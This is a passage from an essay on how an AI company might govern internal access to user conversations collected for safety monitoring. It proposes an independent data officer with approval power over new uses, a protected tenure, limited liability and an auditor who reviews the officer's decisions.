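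An outside auditor has the least to lose by objecting. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust share some of this advantage because they are independent of the company's management and investors and hold no shares (Anthropic, 2026). Since April they have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But an auditor normally arrives after the contractors have read the conversations. The yearly review that Anthropic commissions also covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a bad decision could pass if the right people had signed it.

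An officer can act before the first contractor logs in and must put their own name to the decision, but could still be wrong, lazy or afraid of the chief executive. It therefore seems best to have the committee advise, the officer decide and the auditor examine a sample of the decisions each year. This would be far too much for a clinic with two IT staff, but such a clinic could share an outside officer with other clinics, as the GDPR allows small organisations to do for data protection.

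### What an officer would need in order to refuse

The officer's most important power is control over access. If the proposal's sponsor can get the conversations from a friendly engineer, the officer's refusal won't stop their use. The storage system should require the officer's approval before it opens the data to a new team or connects a new classifier, just as Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval to open a flagged request. The approval would state the purpose and expire after a few months, so that someone has to ask again.

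The officer also needs to hear about changes that staff may not think of as a new use. A product manager would know to ask before hiring contractors to read chats, but an engineer who adds "industrial espionage" to a scanner's list of harms, or lowers the score at which a conversation goes to a reviewer, may see the change as routine maintenance. Automatically notifying the officer of every change to the list, the score or the retention period would solve most of this problem, though the officer would need a few technical staff to read the notices.

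Companies can't dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but they can usually find another reason. A fixed term of perhaps four years, with dismissal only by the board, would be harder to get around. The officer should not receive a bonus tied to revenue or run the safety team whose monitoring they limit, since a head of safety will nearly always see a good reason to keep more data. The officer should also be free to speak to the regulator without asking the legal department first.

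Personal liability should be narrower than in Sullivan's case or under the senior managers regime. An officer would approve every request to look for attacks if liable for each one missed, but refuse them all if liable for every privacy complaint. It makes more sense to penalise officers who hide a new use or sign requests without reviewing them, and to hold the company liable for honest misjudgements.

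The chief executive will sometimes need to overrule the officer, for example if an attack is under way and the officer wants another week to decide. The company could allow this if the chief executive gives written reasons and sends the auditor a copy. It could also publish how many requests the officer received, how many the officer refused, and how often the chief executive overruled the officer. If the officer approved all 60 requests in a year, they may all have been easy to approve, but the auditor should probably read those approvals first.
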